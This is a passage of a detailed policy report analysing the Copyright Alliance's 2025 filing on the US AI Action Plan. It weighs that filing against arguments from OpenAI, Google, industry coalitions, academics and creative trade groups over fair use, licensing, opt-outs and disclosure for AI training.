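# The Copyright Alliance's 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan and the dispute over fair use for AI training

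## What the White House asked, and what OpenAI and Google answered

On March 14, 2025, the Copyright Alliance (2025), a US non-profit that represents more than 2 million individual creators and 15,000 organizations, asked the White House to leave copyright law alone in its planned AI Action Plan. A day earlier, OpenAI and Google had written to the same office to argue that American AI companies need to train their models on copyrighted works, and OpenAI had called this a matter of national security. Officials were still drafting the plan, and nearly forty federal lawsuits over such training were open.

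Training means adjusting an AI model by running it over large collections of data. The dispute concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video. The Alliance took no position on older kinds of AI that are not trained on copyrighted works.

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave three presidential advisers 180 days to produce the Action Plan.

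On February 6 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages by the end of March 15. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, from chips and data centers to export controls. It included copyright only under "intellectual property" and asked no specific question about it. OSTP said it wanted actions that would keep America dominant and spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Both supporters and opponents of the AI companies argued in terms of those goals, so the copyright filings of March 2025 read much like papers on industrial policy.

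The law firm Mintz (2025) reported on March 21 that OSTP had received 8,755 comments. In April the White House (2025) announced more than 10,000. The official count is 10,068, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page on the website of NITRD, the federal computing-research program whose coordination office collected the comments. That count excludes duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed about 755 comments to organizations and academics and more than 9,000 to individuals. It reported that nearly all the individuals raised copyright infringement in AI training, but it gave no tally for this claim, and its analysis concentrated on the 755.

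### Why training raises a copyright question

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and training reproduces works several times over. The clearest official account of this copying is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, two months after the filings. Developers first download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and sort them into filtered datasets, making copies at each step. They then copy the dataset to faster storage. During training, the works pass through the model in batches, which makes further, temporary copies. Software compares the model's output with the real example and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, so that the next output comes closer. Most commenters to the Office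 accepted, or did not dispute, that collecting the data involves copying in the legal sense.

The two sides disagreed about what remains in a model after training. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. Universal Music and other music publishers, in a lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic, listed 500 instances in which a plain request for a popular song's lyrics had returned nearly identical text. The Office drew on the researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann to reconcile the two positions, explaining that the patterns a model learns can be highly abstract or so specific that the pattern is the memorized text. It cited a small test with Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, Meta's Llama 3 model assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent. For each word after that, the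 probability was above 90 percent.

So the legal fight is mostly about whether something excuses the copying. In the United States that something is fair use, which courts developed and which Congress wrote into the statute in 1976. Under the fair use section of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a court has to consider at least four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
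2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, in proportion to the whole;
4. the effect on the work's potential market or its value.

Training usually takes in whole works, so the third factor gives developers little help, and they rely mostly on the first and the fourth. They argue that learning patterns is a new purpose (lawyers call such a use "transformative") and that a model does not replace the books or songs it learned from. There is no formula for weighing the four factors. The House committee behind the 1976 law wrote that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that courts must decide each case on its own facts. Fair use is also a defense that a company raises after an owner sues, so a judge rules on the copying some years after it happened.

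With a text-and-data-mining exception, the legislature decides in advance that people may copy works for computer analysis. The best-known example is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*. It applies to works to which the user has lawful access, and according to *The New Copyright Directive*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, it covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. The European rule is an opt-out system, because owners can remove their works from the exception by reserving their rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website.

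Exceptions, opt-outs and fair use are easy to confuse, and several of the March filings conflate them. An exception doesn't have to include an opt-out. If a court finds fair use, an owner's objection has no legal force of its own, so the developer gets more than Article 4 would give, but has no assurance of that outcome beforehand.

### OpenAI's four steps

OpenAI's March 13 filing, signed by Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, runs to the full 15 pages. Its copyright chapter, "Promoting the Freedom to Learn", takes up little more than a page. When OpenAI (2025) announced the filing, it said the copyright proposals updated its Economic Blueprint, a policy paper released in January, while the rest came from that paper.

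Lehane first argued that OpenAI trains its models not to replicate works for the public to consume. He wrote that they extract "patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" and use these to make something new, without eroding the commercial value of the originals. These claims address the first and fourth fair use factors in the statute. He gave no evidence for the claim about commercial value. The claim about replication describes an aim, and OpenAI had acknowledged to the Copyright Office that some memorization can occur, though it and other companies called this rare and unintended.

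Lehane also claimed that America has so many AI startups, so much investment and so many breakthroughs "largely because" fair use promotes AI development. He argued that Europe's opt-outs make the supply of data less predictable, which hurts small newcomers most. Britain was considering the same arrangement. "Largely" is a strong word, since Lehane did not try to separate the effect of copyright law from that of American capital, chips or universities. Other countries with permissive rules, such as Japan and Singapore, had not grown an AI industry on the American scale.

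The third step concerns China, where the developer DeepSeek had recently released a reasoning model called R1. Lehane rated R1 "at best on par" with several US models but took it as proof that the American lead was small and shrinking. Because the Chinese state backs its critical industries, he saw "little doubt" that developers there would have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data.

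The filing became famous for concluding from this that if China's developers have such access and American companies have to do without fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The conclusion requires both conditions, and American judges can decide only the second. It also depends on an assumption Lehane did not state, that the data a company could not get by license or from the public domain is enough to decide the race.

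A few pages earlier in the filing, Lehane listed "copyright arbitrage" among China's advantages, meaning the benefit it draws from democracies whose laws hold back their own developers. Some of these democracies, like the EU, shrink the supply of training data through opt-outs. Others "do not clearly protect AI training by statute", and his example was the United States. This complaint fits poorly with the copyright chapter, where he praised American law, including fair use, as a "balanced and predictable framework". OpenAI faced a string of copyright suits, so it had reason to doubt that the law was predictable. The complaint is also the nearest OpenAI came to saying that Congress should act. In 2023 it had told the Copyright Office that legislation would be premature.

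It did not take that last step. The chapter ends with four requests to the government:

- to shape international discussions of copyright and AI, and keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms;
- to assess how much data American AI firms can get, and whether other countries are restricting it;
- to open up more data that the government holds or supports, which would matter most if copyright rules tightened;
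- to monitor domestic policy debates and lawsuits, and weigh in where "fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

None of these four requests is for a new statutory exemption, though press reports and opponents described the filing that way. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* is a typical headline. That description is wrong about the legal instrument but closer to right about the effect, since it would make little difference to an author whose book was used for training without permission or payment whether a statute or a fair use ruling had allowed it. The last request had the most immediate bearing on authors because it was an invitation for the administration to support the companies in court, for example with an amicus brief (an argument from someone who is not a party to the case).

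### Google and the industry coalition

Google filed on the same day and wrote far less about copyright. Google's response to OSTP (2025) covers it in one three-sentence paragraph, under a heading in which Google asks the government to ensure access to "openly available data that enable fair learning". The response then lists privacy and patents as two other areas of law that can also impede that access.

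Google's paragraph relies on the phrase "balanced copyright rules" and gives fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions as examples. US law has no text-and-data-mining exception. A few weeks earlier, Google (2025) had used similar language in its response to a British government consultation, saying that AI had taken root in countries with either fair use or a mining exception that covers commercial uses, "such as Japan and Singapore". Together, the two filings show that Google would accept either rule as long as it covered commercial training. In its US filing, Google asked the administration to "preserve" access to data and did not propose that Congress pass any copyright legislation.

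Google's reason was also more practical than OpenAI's. Such rules, it wrote, let developers train on publicly available works with little effect on the owners, and spare them talks with data holders that are often slow, one-sided and "highly unpredictable". Google thereby conceded that developers could negotiate, but objected to the time and uncertainty involved. It chose a sympathetic example, AI systems that sift scientific papers for new hypotheses. It gave no evidence on how training affects the income of novelists or news publishers, who dispute that the impact is insignificant. Later in the filing, Google also opposed disclosure rules that would force companies to reveal trade secrets, while copyright owners wanted to know what had gone into the models.

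OpenAI built its copyright chapter around the threat from China, while Google wrote generally of a "global AI competition" and named China only when discussing patents. There, it worried that foreign holders of wrongly granted US patents could block American firms. Google never claimed that America would lose the race because of China's access to copyrighted data. The national-security argument for fair use was therefore OpenAI's in March 2025, and it is a mistake to attribute it to "the tech companies" as a group.

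AI Progress (2025), a lobbying coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to OSTP on March 14. It mentioned China in one sentence, saying that Beijing was considering copyright rules friendlier to developers. It also cited Singapore and Japan, which had already adopted such rules. On the law, the coalition went further than OpenAI or Google had alone. It asked policymakers to "affirm that it is a protected fair use to train on publicly available works", and said that training must count as fair use "as a matter of law".

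That is an odd request, because Congress declined to define fair use on the grounds that each case depends on its own facts. "Publicly available" is also a broad category, since a work can be on the internet without its owner's consent. To support its position, AI Progress cited a line of rulings. In 1992 an appeals court allowed a game maker to copy a rival's code to learn how to write compatible games, and in 2015 another allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool. Under the coalition's own test, a fair use serves a new purpose and does not substitute for the original in the market. A model that can write fiction is a harder case under that test than a search index, which nobody reads instead of a novel, and those rulings did not involve such a model.

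The coalition also opposed a statutory license, under which the law itself would permit the use and the developer would pay a royalty. Existing licenses of this kind cover millions of works, and AI Progress doubted that anyone could run one for billions, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also opposed any law forcing developers to disclose their training data, arguing that disclosure would give foreign competitors confidential know-how.

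Groups other than AI developers also supported fair use. The Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, told OSTP that training is "a quintessential fair use". In *LCA Comments on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Library Copyright Alliance asked that courts treat the ingestion of content for AI as fair use, and that license terms waiving that right not be enforced.

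### Two independent versions of the argument

In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argued for fair use more carefully than either company did. He has written for years about what he calls nonexpressive copying, in which nobody reads or enjoys the copy. American courts have accepted such copying for plagiarism detection, library search and reverse engineering, and Sag argued that training belongs in the same category. He expected the plaintiffs in the pending cases to fail if they tried to halt training altogether, but he acknowledged that they might succeed, and most of his submission is about what would happen if they did.

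Sag answered that training would move abroad. A developer needs an exception to copyright only while it is making copies, and on Sag's account a finished model is in general neither a copy of its training data nor a derivative work. A company could therefore train a model in Singapore, Israel or Japan, then serve American customers from there or bring the model to the United States. American authors would gain little from their victory, and the country would lose the industry. Sag's argument relies on competition from friendly democracies and trading partners with permissive statutes. It does not depend on China, though he did remark that Beijing would change its copyright law "almost instantaneously" if the law got in the way.

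The argument is weakest in its claim about the finished model. If some weights hold memorized works, as the U.S. Copyright Office concluded they can, copying those weights onto an American server may itself infringe copyright, and bringing the model into the United States is legally riskier than Sag supposed. Keeping the model overseas would avoid that problem, but would not settle whether the outputs it sends to users in the United States infringe.

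Sag also calculated how long one newspaper would take to supply a model's training data. Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. On generous assumptions, the print edition of the *New York Times* yields about 1.82 million tokens a week, so it would need some 158,500 years to fill one training set. Sag called licensing on the scale of a frontier model "a fantasy", though he accepted that it was useful for obtaining premium data behind paywalls. His calculation for a single newspaper shows that a developer would need a very large number of licensors, or collective bodies to act for them, but it does not estimate what such an arrangement would cost.

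Sag wanted the government "ready to act" if the courts rejected fair use for training. He said Congress would have to pass a law, either to restore the principle that training is typically fair use or to create a specific exemption. He saw no way to do this by agency rule or executive action. On that view, the affirmation that AI Progress wanted from policymakers would have settled little unless it came from Congress.

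In its comment, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, urged OSTP not to wait for AI developers to lose in court before acting. The comment adapts *Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition*, a paper its author wrote with Tim Hwang. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringement, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. Damages for a dataset of one million protected works would therefore be between $750 million and $150 billion, and at the highest rate seven million works would bring them above $1 trillion. Some plaintiffs had also asked judges to order the destruction of models. The foundation argued that the losses would spread to chip makers and data centers, and then to the armed forces, which adapt commercial models from Meta and OpenAI. It shared Sag's concern that even without a defeat, years of uncertainty might persuade developers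 to leave the country.

The Foundation for American Innovation described a mechanism for its claim about China, whereas Lehane had only asserted "little doubt". It wrote that China applies strict rules to AI services open to its public and looser ones to models meant for enterprise, education or research, which it exempts from content and data restrictions, including copyright limits. Readers can at least check this claim against the regulations.

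The foundation's main recommendation was that Congress pass a bill declaring "all forms of training AI systems" a fair use. The headlines had attributed this request for a statute to OpenAI and Google. The foundation also recommended trade deals to secure foreign training data, a new federal bureau to release government datasets, and a task force to agree on a common technical signal that creators could use to keep their work out of training. It called opting out "an important right to preserve", although under its own bill only "strong norms" would have backed the signal.

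## What the Copyright Alliance told the White House

The Copyright Alliance launched in Washington in May 2007. Its founders were the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the music-licensing societies ASCAP and BMI, and Universal. It began with 29 member organizations from entertainment, the arts, technology and sports, including Microsoft, according to the Songwriters Hall of Fame's *Newly Launched Copyright Alliance To Promote Creativity, Jobs And Growth Through Copyright*.

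The Copyright Alliance claims to represent more than 2 million creators. Its web page *Individual creators* breaks the number down by profession. It lists 1.3 million songwriters, about seven in ten of the people it itemizes, and a little over 9,000 authors. Most of the songwriters presumably count because they belong to a society such as ASCAP or BMI. In an undated biography of its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, the Copyright Alliance put its individual artists and creators at 8,000. The group speaks for the interests of the 2 million, but few of them have joined it themselves.

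The Alliance is small, with revenue of about $2.1 million for the year to March 2024, according to ProPublica's *Copyright Alliance*, a page of data from the group's tax filings. Only $40,000 of that was contributions, and nearly all the rest was income from "program services", a heading under which associations often report membership dues. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Motion Picture Association Inc* (2026) lists payments to the Alliance from the MPA, Hollywood's trade association, of $525,000 for 2022, $402,572 for 2023 and $350,000 for 2024. The 2023 payment equals about a fifth of the Alliance's revenue in the nearest financial year.

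Kupferschmid, who has run the Copyright Alliance since 2015, signed its ten-page filing of March 14, 2025. He was previously director of intellectual property at the Office of the US Trade Representative, and the filing treats foreign copyright exceptions largely as trade barriers. It doesn't mention the submissions OpenAI and Google had sent to the same office the day before, which he would hardly have had time to address. Parts of the text were probably written before the White House's request, since one footnote lists a cited website as last visited in July 2023. The filing still responds to the companies' argument, which they had been making to the U.S. Copyright Office since 2023.

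### Leaving fair use to the courts

Kupferschmid's main legal argument is that federal courts are "best positioned" to decide whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, so Congress does not need to write an exception for AI. The Copyright Alliance wrote that courts had applied fair use for over a century, through the arrival of the photocopier, the VCR, the internet and digital music services. The answer for AI training, it argued, depends on facts that differ from case to case, and "nearly forty" lawsuits had already put such facts before judges.

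The history he cited favors neither side. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that taping a television program at home to watch later was fair use, and one of the losing parties was Universal, which later co-founded the Alliance. Courts also had help from Congress with some new technologies. The Music Modernization Act of 2018, which the Alliance supported, gave streaming services a blanket license for musical compositions. This history supports the more modest claim that judges can deal with fair use and Congress can wait until they have.

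To show that copyright owners were not alone in this view, Kupferschmid quoted three comments sent to the Copyright Office in 2023. OpenAI had written that "legislative changes to copyright would be premature at this time". Google had said that existing doctrines were flexible enough to handle many of the situations AI was likely to create, and that courts were "the appropriate first venues" for applying them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had described existing law as "capable of addressing issues related to artificial intelligence".

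In both years OpenAI and Google believed that existing law already allowed training, so despite these quotations, they had not quite reversed themselves by March 2025. The change, at least for OpenAI, was that by 2025 it wanted the administration to weigh in on the lawsuits.

The quotations support Kupferschmid's narrow point that no new statute was needed, but they are not evidence that the companies shared his view of what current law requires. The Alliance evidently still found them persuasive, because it repeated them in October 2025 in its *Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), again without mentioning the March filings.

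### Copyright and the president's three goals

Kupferschmid argued that copyright already serves the three goals of Trump's executive order: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He started with the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress "promote the progress of science and useful arts" by giving authors exclusive rights for a limited time. He argued that those rights let people earn a living from creative work, that this work makes the country competitive, and that generative AI could not exist without the people who produce it.

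This argument has two gaps. Kupferschmid mentioned national security in the heading and opening sentences but gave no separate argument for it. He also wrote of "Constitutional guarantees that protect copyright owners", although the clause gives Congress a power and lets it decide how far the rights extend. Congress could use the same power to write an exception for training. The Alliance's better argument is that such an exception would be unwise, which it supported with economic arguments.

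*Copyright Industries in the U.S. Economy* (Dutra and Stoner, 2025) reports that the "core" copyright industries added $2.096 trillion to US output in 2023, or 7.66 percent of GDP, and employed 11.6 million people, or 5.43 percent of the workforce. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of trade associations for publishers, film companies, record labels and game makers, commissioned the study. The MPA, a member, gave the coalition $200,000 a year from 2022 to 2024, according to OpenGrants. In the study's preface, the coalition says such studies provide "a compelling argument for improved laws, enforcement, and market access".

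The sponsor's interest in the results doesn't make the numbers wrong. Dutra and Stoner took almost all of them from government statistics and followed an international guide in deciding which industries to count. The job figures are a partial exception because they come from the modeling firm IMPLAN, which includes proprietors and seasonal workers and so often reports higher totals than public datasets do. That choice is defensible for an industry with many freelancers.

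The Alliance quoted the study as finding that copyright industries make up "an increasingly large percentage" of GDP, but the core industries' share moved only between 7.61 and 7.70 percent from 2020 to 2023, and Dutra and Stoner call it "approximately constant". The Alliance also wrote that these industries grew more than three times as fast as the rest of the economy, which is accurate. Dutra and Stoner put the industries' real growth at 9.23 percent a year, "almost threefold" the 3.41 percent for the economy as a whole. Without the core industries, the economy grew by about 2.9 percent a year, less than a third of the industries' rate.

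The copyright industries could grow that fast and keep the same share of GDP only because their prices barely changed in those years, while prices in general rose by about 5 percent a year. Growth is measured after inflation, but the share of GDP is measured in current dollars. The growth figure therefore reflects more output at flat prices, not a growing share of national income.

Dutra and Stoner also count "software in all formats, including video games" among the core industries, alongside books, newspapers, films, recorded music and broadcasting. The $2 trillion therefore includes contributions from companies on the other side of the fair use dispute. Microsoft, one of the Alliance's members at its launch, belonged to AI Progress in 2025. Average pay in the core industries was $141,880, one and a half times the national average, and programmers probably raise that figure more than writers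 do.

The Alliance could fairly reply that code is copyrighted and that developers train models on it too. The Copyright Alliance lists software companies among those it represents, and Kupferschmid wrote that some of its members develop generative AI themselves. But the $2 trillion then measures what both sides have at stake, not what the economy would lose if courts or Congress allowed unlicensed training. Kupferschmid did not estimate that loss.

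### Licenses as a cost of business

The argument about markets was better suited to a Republican White House. Kupferschmid wrote that licenses for copyrighted works are a cost like computer chips and cloud services, which nobody disputes AI companies have to pay for. He listed organizations that had begun licensing for AI or were preparing to, including the Associated Press, News Corp, Condé Nast, Elsevier, Getty Images and Universal Music Group. The Copyright Alliance took these deals as proof that "the market is working" and warned that a new exception would stunt its growth. Kupferschmid argued that even proposing an exception could do damage, because it would give developers a reason to delay signing licenses and wait for a law that made payment unnecessary.

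That warning about waiting is plausible, but it applies equally to the lawsuits, because a developer that expects to win on fair use also has a reason not to sign a license. The Alliance wanted the courts to resolve the legal uncertainty in their own time, but that uncertainty was holding back some of the licensing it wanted to protect.

The comparison with chips is weaker. It assumes that a company has to pay for copying a web page just as it has to pay for a chip, which is what the lawsuits dispute. Sag, whose case against mass licensing the White House had also received, later argued that the deals in the headlines cover "a tiny fraction" of the data that leading models need. The News/Media Alliance, a Copyright Alliance member that represents newspaper and magazine publishers, welcomed the licensing market's growth in a statement for a Senate hearing in July 2025, but said that partnerships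 with AI developers "have not yet broadly materialized".

Kupferschmid also wrote that developers "can and should pay" for the value they get from copyrighted works. This is hard to reconcile with leaving fair use to the courts, since a judge ruling case by case may find that some training requires no payment. He called American copyright law "unequivocally an 'opt-in' regime", although fair use allows use without permission. In a footnote, he described generative AI as often producing material that "acts as a substitute for the ingested works", but whether it does is a question judges have to decide under the fourth fair use factor.

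The Alliance would probably answer that it is an advocate, and can accept the courts' authority while arguing for a particular ruling. It says it regularly files amicus briefs. Its list of deals is also useful in court, because copyright owners argue that market harm under the fourth fair use factor includes the fees they could have earned by licensing works for training. Each new deal makes it easier to prove that such a market exists. Developers object that this reasoning is circular, because an unpaid fee is a loss only if the owner had a right to it.

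The Motion Picture Association, which co-founded and funds the Alliance, took a position without this tension. It told the same Senate hearing that sweeping claims that training is always, or never, lawful "are neither helpful nor correct".

### China

Kupferschmid accepted much of OpenAI's description of China but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that strong protection for creators "sets us apart from China" and from other countries that circumvent or weaken copyright, and gives America its advantage over them. If countries compete by taking shortcuts around intellectual property, he argued, the result will be "a global race to the bottom".

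OpenAI worried that a rival with more data might build better models in the next few years, while Kupferschmid worried about the supply of films, songs, journalism and books, which depends on people expecting to be paid for them. Both could be right, but the Alliance's filing has no direct answer to the problem of foreign copying. Strict enforcement in the US does nothing to stop a Chinese laboratory from copying American novels without permission, and it may raise costs for the laboratory's American competitors.

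Its evidence on China was thin as well. Kupferschmid mentioned "challenges to IP protection" in newer Chinese AI technologies but gave no example. He did not mention Japan or Singapore, friendly countries whose permissive rules Google had praised, or show any damage to their creative industries. By the Alliance's reasoning, these countries had also joined the race to the bottom, so comparing them would have been the hardest test of his argument.

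### "No touch", with one exception

The Trump administration had promised a "light touch" in regulating AI, but Kupferschmid asked for "no touch" on copyright and licensing. This meant no new exception, no opt-out law and no policy that interfered with an owner's choice of whether to license a work. It would also have ruled out the administration taking AI developers' side in court, which OpenAI wanted. The administration took their side in September 2026, when the Justice Department urged a federal court to hold that training is fair use, as reported in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

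The Alliance asked the administration to press other governments, in bilateral and multilateral talks, to reject broad copyright exceptions and to promote licensing and record-keeping. Kupferschmid reminded the White House that the first Trump administration had resisted attempts to weaken copyright in its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

At home there was one exception to "no touch". The Alliance wanted a rule on transparency for developers whose models are available to the public and who train them on works they neither own nor license. They would have to:

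- keep "adequate and proportionate" records of those works;
- meet standards for how they collect, retain and disclose them;
- make the records public and searchable "as appropriate".

The "no touch" slogan overstates Kupferschmid's position, since he wanted the government to leave copyright owners' rights alone and put a new disclosure duty on developers. He first presented disclosure as a fallback, the one area for a light touch *if* the administration decided to deal with copyright and AI at all. A few lines later he dropped the condition and wrote that developers "should be required" to disclose. In the conclusion he asked that the Action Plan require it.

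That combination is defensible. A disclosure rule would leave the law on ownership and fair use unchanged, and it would help the courts do the job the Alliance assigns them, because an author who cannot find out whether a company copied her book cannot easily sue. Since the rule would cover only unlicensed works, it would also give companies a reason to license.

The scope of this disclosure makes it difficult. Copyright covers nearly every recent text or picture on the web, so "works they neither own nor license" includes most of what a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) collects. Kupferschmid did not say whether developers could just list websites or would have to identify each work. He cited the Content Authenticity Initiative and schemes that help people trace the source of an AI system's output as existing good practice, but recording billions of training inputs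 is a different task. AI Progress and Google objected to disclosure on the separate ground that it would expose trade secrets, which he did not address.

### One song in many places

The filing is most concrete on opt-outs, which the Alliance asked the administration to oppose "whether in the U.S. or abroad". Kupferschmid gave the example of a single song, which can be on a streaming service, in the background of a video somebody uploaded to a social network, in an advertisement, and on a website as lyrics or sheet music.

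Suppose the songwriter wants to keep the song out of training. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. She can put one on her own site, but robots.txt applies to a web address rather than to the work, so a crawler that reaches the lyrics site will find only that site's instructions. To protect the song, she would have to persuade the streaming service, the social network and the lyrics site to post the right instructions, and then do the same for every new copy. Pirate sites would ignore her. If a developer had already trained a model on the song, opting out would come too late, because removing whole works from a trained model is difficult at scale.

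Kupferschmid also said that crawler operators can choose whether to comply with robots.txt, and that its designers did not have AI training in mind. An owner who uses it to keep AI companies out may also disappear from search engines. European law requires a reservation of rights to be machine-readable, but he said it was unclear what that meant, citing *Kneschke v. LAION*, a 2024 case in which a Hamburg court had raised the question.

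The point about search engines is only partly right. A site can name the crawlers its instructions apply to, so in principle it can admit a search engine and block an AI company. In practice this often fails, for reasons the News/Media Alliance gave in its Senate statement. Some AI crawlers disguise themselves as human readers or as other companies' crawlers. Meta and Google hold that programs fetching a page at a user's request need not follow robots.txt. Other firms collect pages for search indexing with the publisher's consent, then sell them for AI training.

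The song example is persuasive against any opt-out that works by location, but less so against one that identifies the song itself. Video platforms already match uploads against databases of known recordings, and a law could require AI developers to check their datasets against a similar register. Lyrics and sheet music would need other methods, and someone would have to pay for these checks. Still, Kupferschmid's claim that no workable mechanism "is likely to exist in the future" goes well beyond his evidence, which concerned the tools of early 2025.

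The example is also a problem for the Alliance's own proposals. A developer that cannot honor an opt-out because it cannot recognize a song in the background of a stranger's video will also have trouble finding the owner to ask for a license or listing the song in a public record. The Alliance would probably answer that the rule determines who has to identify the copies. With an opt-out, the songwriter must search the internet for copies of her own work, and developers may use any she misses. If permission is required first, the developer must find out what it is copying, and it can leave out anything it cannot identify.

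## The creative sector's reaction and the July 2025 Action Plan

Many other creative groups wrote to OSTP around the same time as the Copyright Alliance, but the press focused mostly on the film stars. More than 400 people in entertainment, including Cate Blanchett, Guillermo del Toro, Paul McCartney and Ben Stiller, signed an open letter asking the White House not to weaken copyright for AI training. According to MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws*, Natasha Lyonne and Bryn Mooser, co-founders of the studio Asteria Film, circulated the letter among friends and colleagues. They submitted the signatures they had by midday on Saturday, March 15, the last day for comments, and kept collecting more for an amended version. Asteria has itself made content with AI, so the letter was not a protest against the technology.

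The signatories accused OpenAI and Google of wanting to "remove all legal protections and existing guardrails" on the use of copyrighted work for training, as PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported. Neither company had asked for that. None of OpenAI's four requests would have repealed a protection, and Google wanted the government to "preserve" access to data. Under either proposal, a studio could still have sued a pirate, or a developer whose model reproduced its film. The companies did want to train on works without the owner having a right to refuse or charge. The signatories also wrote that AI companies need only do "what the law requires" and negotiate licenses, but the courts were still deciding whether the law requires licenses.

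The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for something closer to what the signatories feared. PYMNTS reported that the firm told OSTP that "legacy media companies" were "waging war" on the use of their data, and asked the government to clarify that current law allows training on copyrighted works. It also wanted the Justice Department to file statements in the pending lawsuits explaining that training is fair use. OpenAI had only asked the administration to weigh in where principles were at risk.

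According to the letter, arts and entertainment provide 2.3 million American jobs and $229 billion in annual wages. The Motion Picture Association (2025) gave the same figures in its filing, but for film, television and streaming alone, in 2023. The figures would therefore leave out much of the work of the musicians who signed, and they include many people who do no creative work. The association counted nearly 312,000 jobs in making and marketing films and shows, and nearly 544,000 in distribution, which includes cinemas and cable companies. That leaves more than 1.4 million, many of them presumably at suppliers such as caterers, florists and dry cleaners. The signatories did not estimate how much of the industry unlicensed training would destroy.

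Dozens of newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital joined in with an editorial calling the companies' filings "self-serving proposals", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025). Eight Alden papers were suing OpenAI at the time. Axios, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, gave a better reply to the China argument in *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely*. It pointed out that Chinese companies also get more sensor data because the state watches its citizens so closely, and asked whether America should permit the same surveillance. The comparison shows that a rival's advantage is not enough reason to drop a protection, though it doesn't show how much copyrighted data matters in the race.

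### The other trade groups

Like the Copyright Alliance, four trade associations opposed new exceptions for training and wanted licensing to grow through voluntary deals: the News/Media Alliance, the Motion Picture Association, the Association of American Publishers (AAP) and the Digital Media Licensing Association (DMLA). The DMLA, which represents photographers, illustrators and picture agencies, repeated long passages of the Copyright Alliance's text almost word for word, so not all of this agreement was independent. The repeated text included the example of the song that turns up in many places, although the DMLA mostly licenses images.

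The groups were less united on whether to leave the matter to the courts. The News/Media Alliance wrote that these issues were "best left to the courts", yet it also wanted the Action Plan to "require those wishing to use protected content to negotiate and pay for it", which would have left the courts little to decide. The Motion Picture Association stuck to supporting case-by-case rulings.

The creative-sector groups differed most over disclosure. The DMLA asked for "mandatory public disclosure" of where commercial developers get their unlicensed training data. It argued that the burden would be light because developers of open-source models commonly publish their datasets. But those developers do so voluntarily, while Google and AI Progress wanted to keep such information secret. The AAP wanted the administration to work with Congress on transparency requirements. The News/Media Alliance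 wanted publishers to be able to find out which of their articles a developer had collected and who runs the crawlers on their sites, but it left open whether government or industry should set the standard. The Alliance would have excluded licensed and proprietary material from disclosure, which answers part of the trade-secret objection.

The Motion Picture Association was the most cautious. It saw "benefits" in record-keeping but warned against broad rules and wanted to exempt creators who use AI tools built on their own or licensed content. Its members, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon's film studio, have an obvious interest in such tools. Amazon also belonged to AI Progress, which opposed disclosure laws altogether. The DMLA, which represents picture agencies, wanted regulation to ensure that AI-generated content carries a label, backed by watermarks and registries. The Motion Picture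 Association, by contrast, saw no reason to put "MADE WITH AI" on a superhero scene and thought that forcing studios to do so could violate the First Amendment.

Book publishers emphasized piracy more than the other groups did. In its summary of its filing, the Association of American Publishers called the use of pirate repositories for training "clearly illegal" and asked the White House to denounce it. It also wanted law enforcement to pursue pirate sites, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to use their powers against unfair competition, according to *AAP Submits AI Recommendations to White House* (Hershberger, 2025). The DMLA cited pirated copies mainly as another reason opt-outs fail, much as the Copyright Alliance had. The News/Media Alliance focused on crawlers, probably because a developer can take most news articles directly from the publisher's website.

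The Motion Picture Association criticized the text-and-data-mining exceptions in Japan and Singapore, countries that the Copyright Alliance had left out of its discussion of foreign law. It argued that the exceptions are too broad and probably break the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties. Under that test, an exception must cover only special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The argument is stronger against Singapore, where owners cannot opt out. The association itself noted that Japan's exception does not apply where a use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", which is very close to the third step. The association offered no evidence of losses in either country.

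### Authors in favor of fair use

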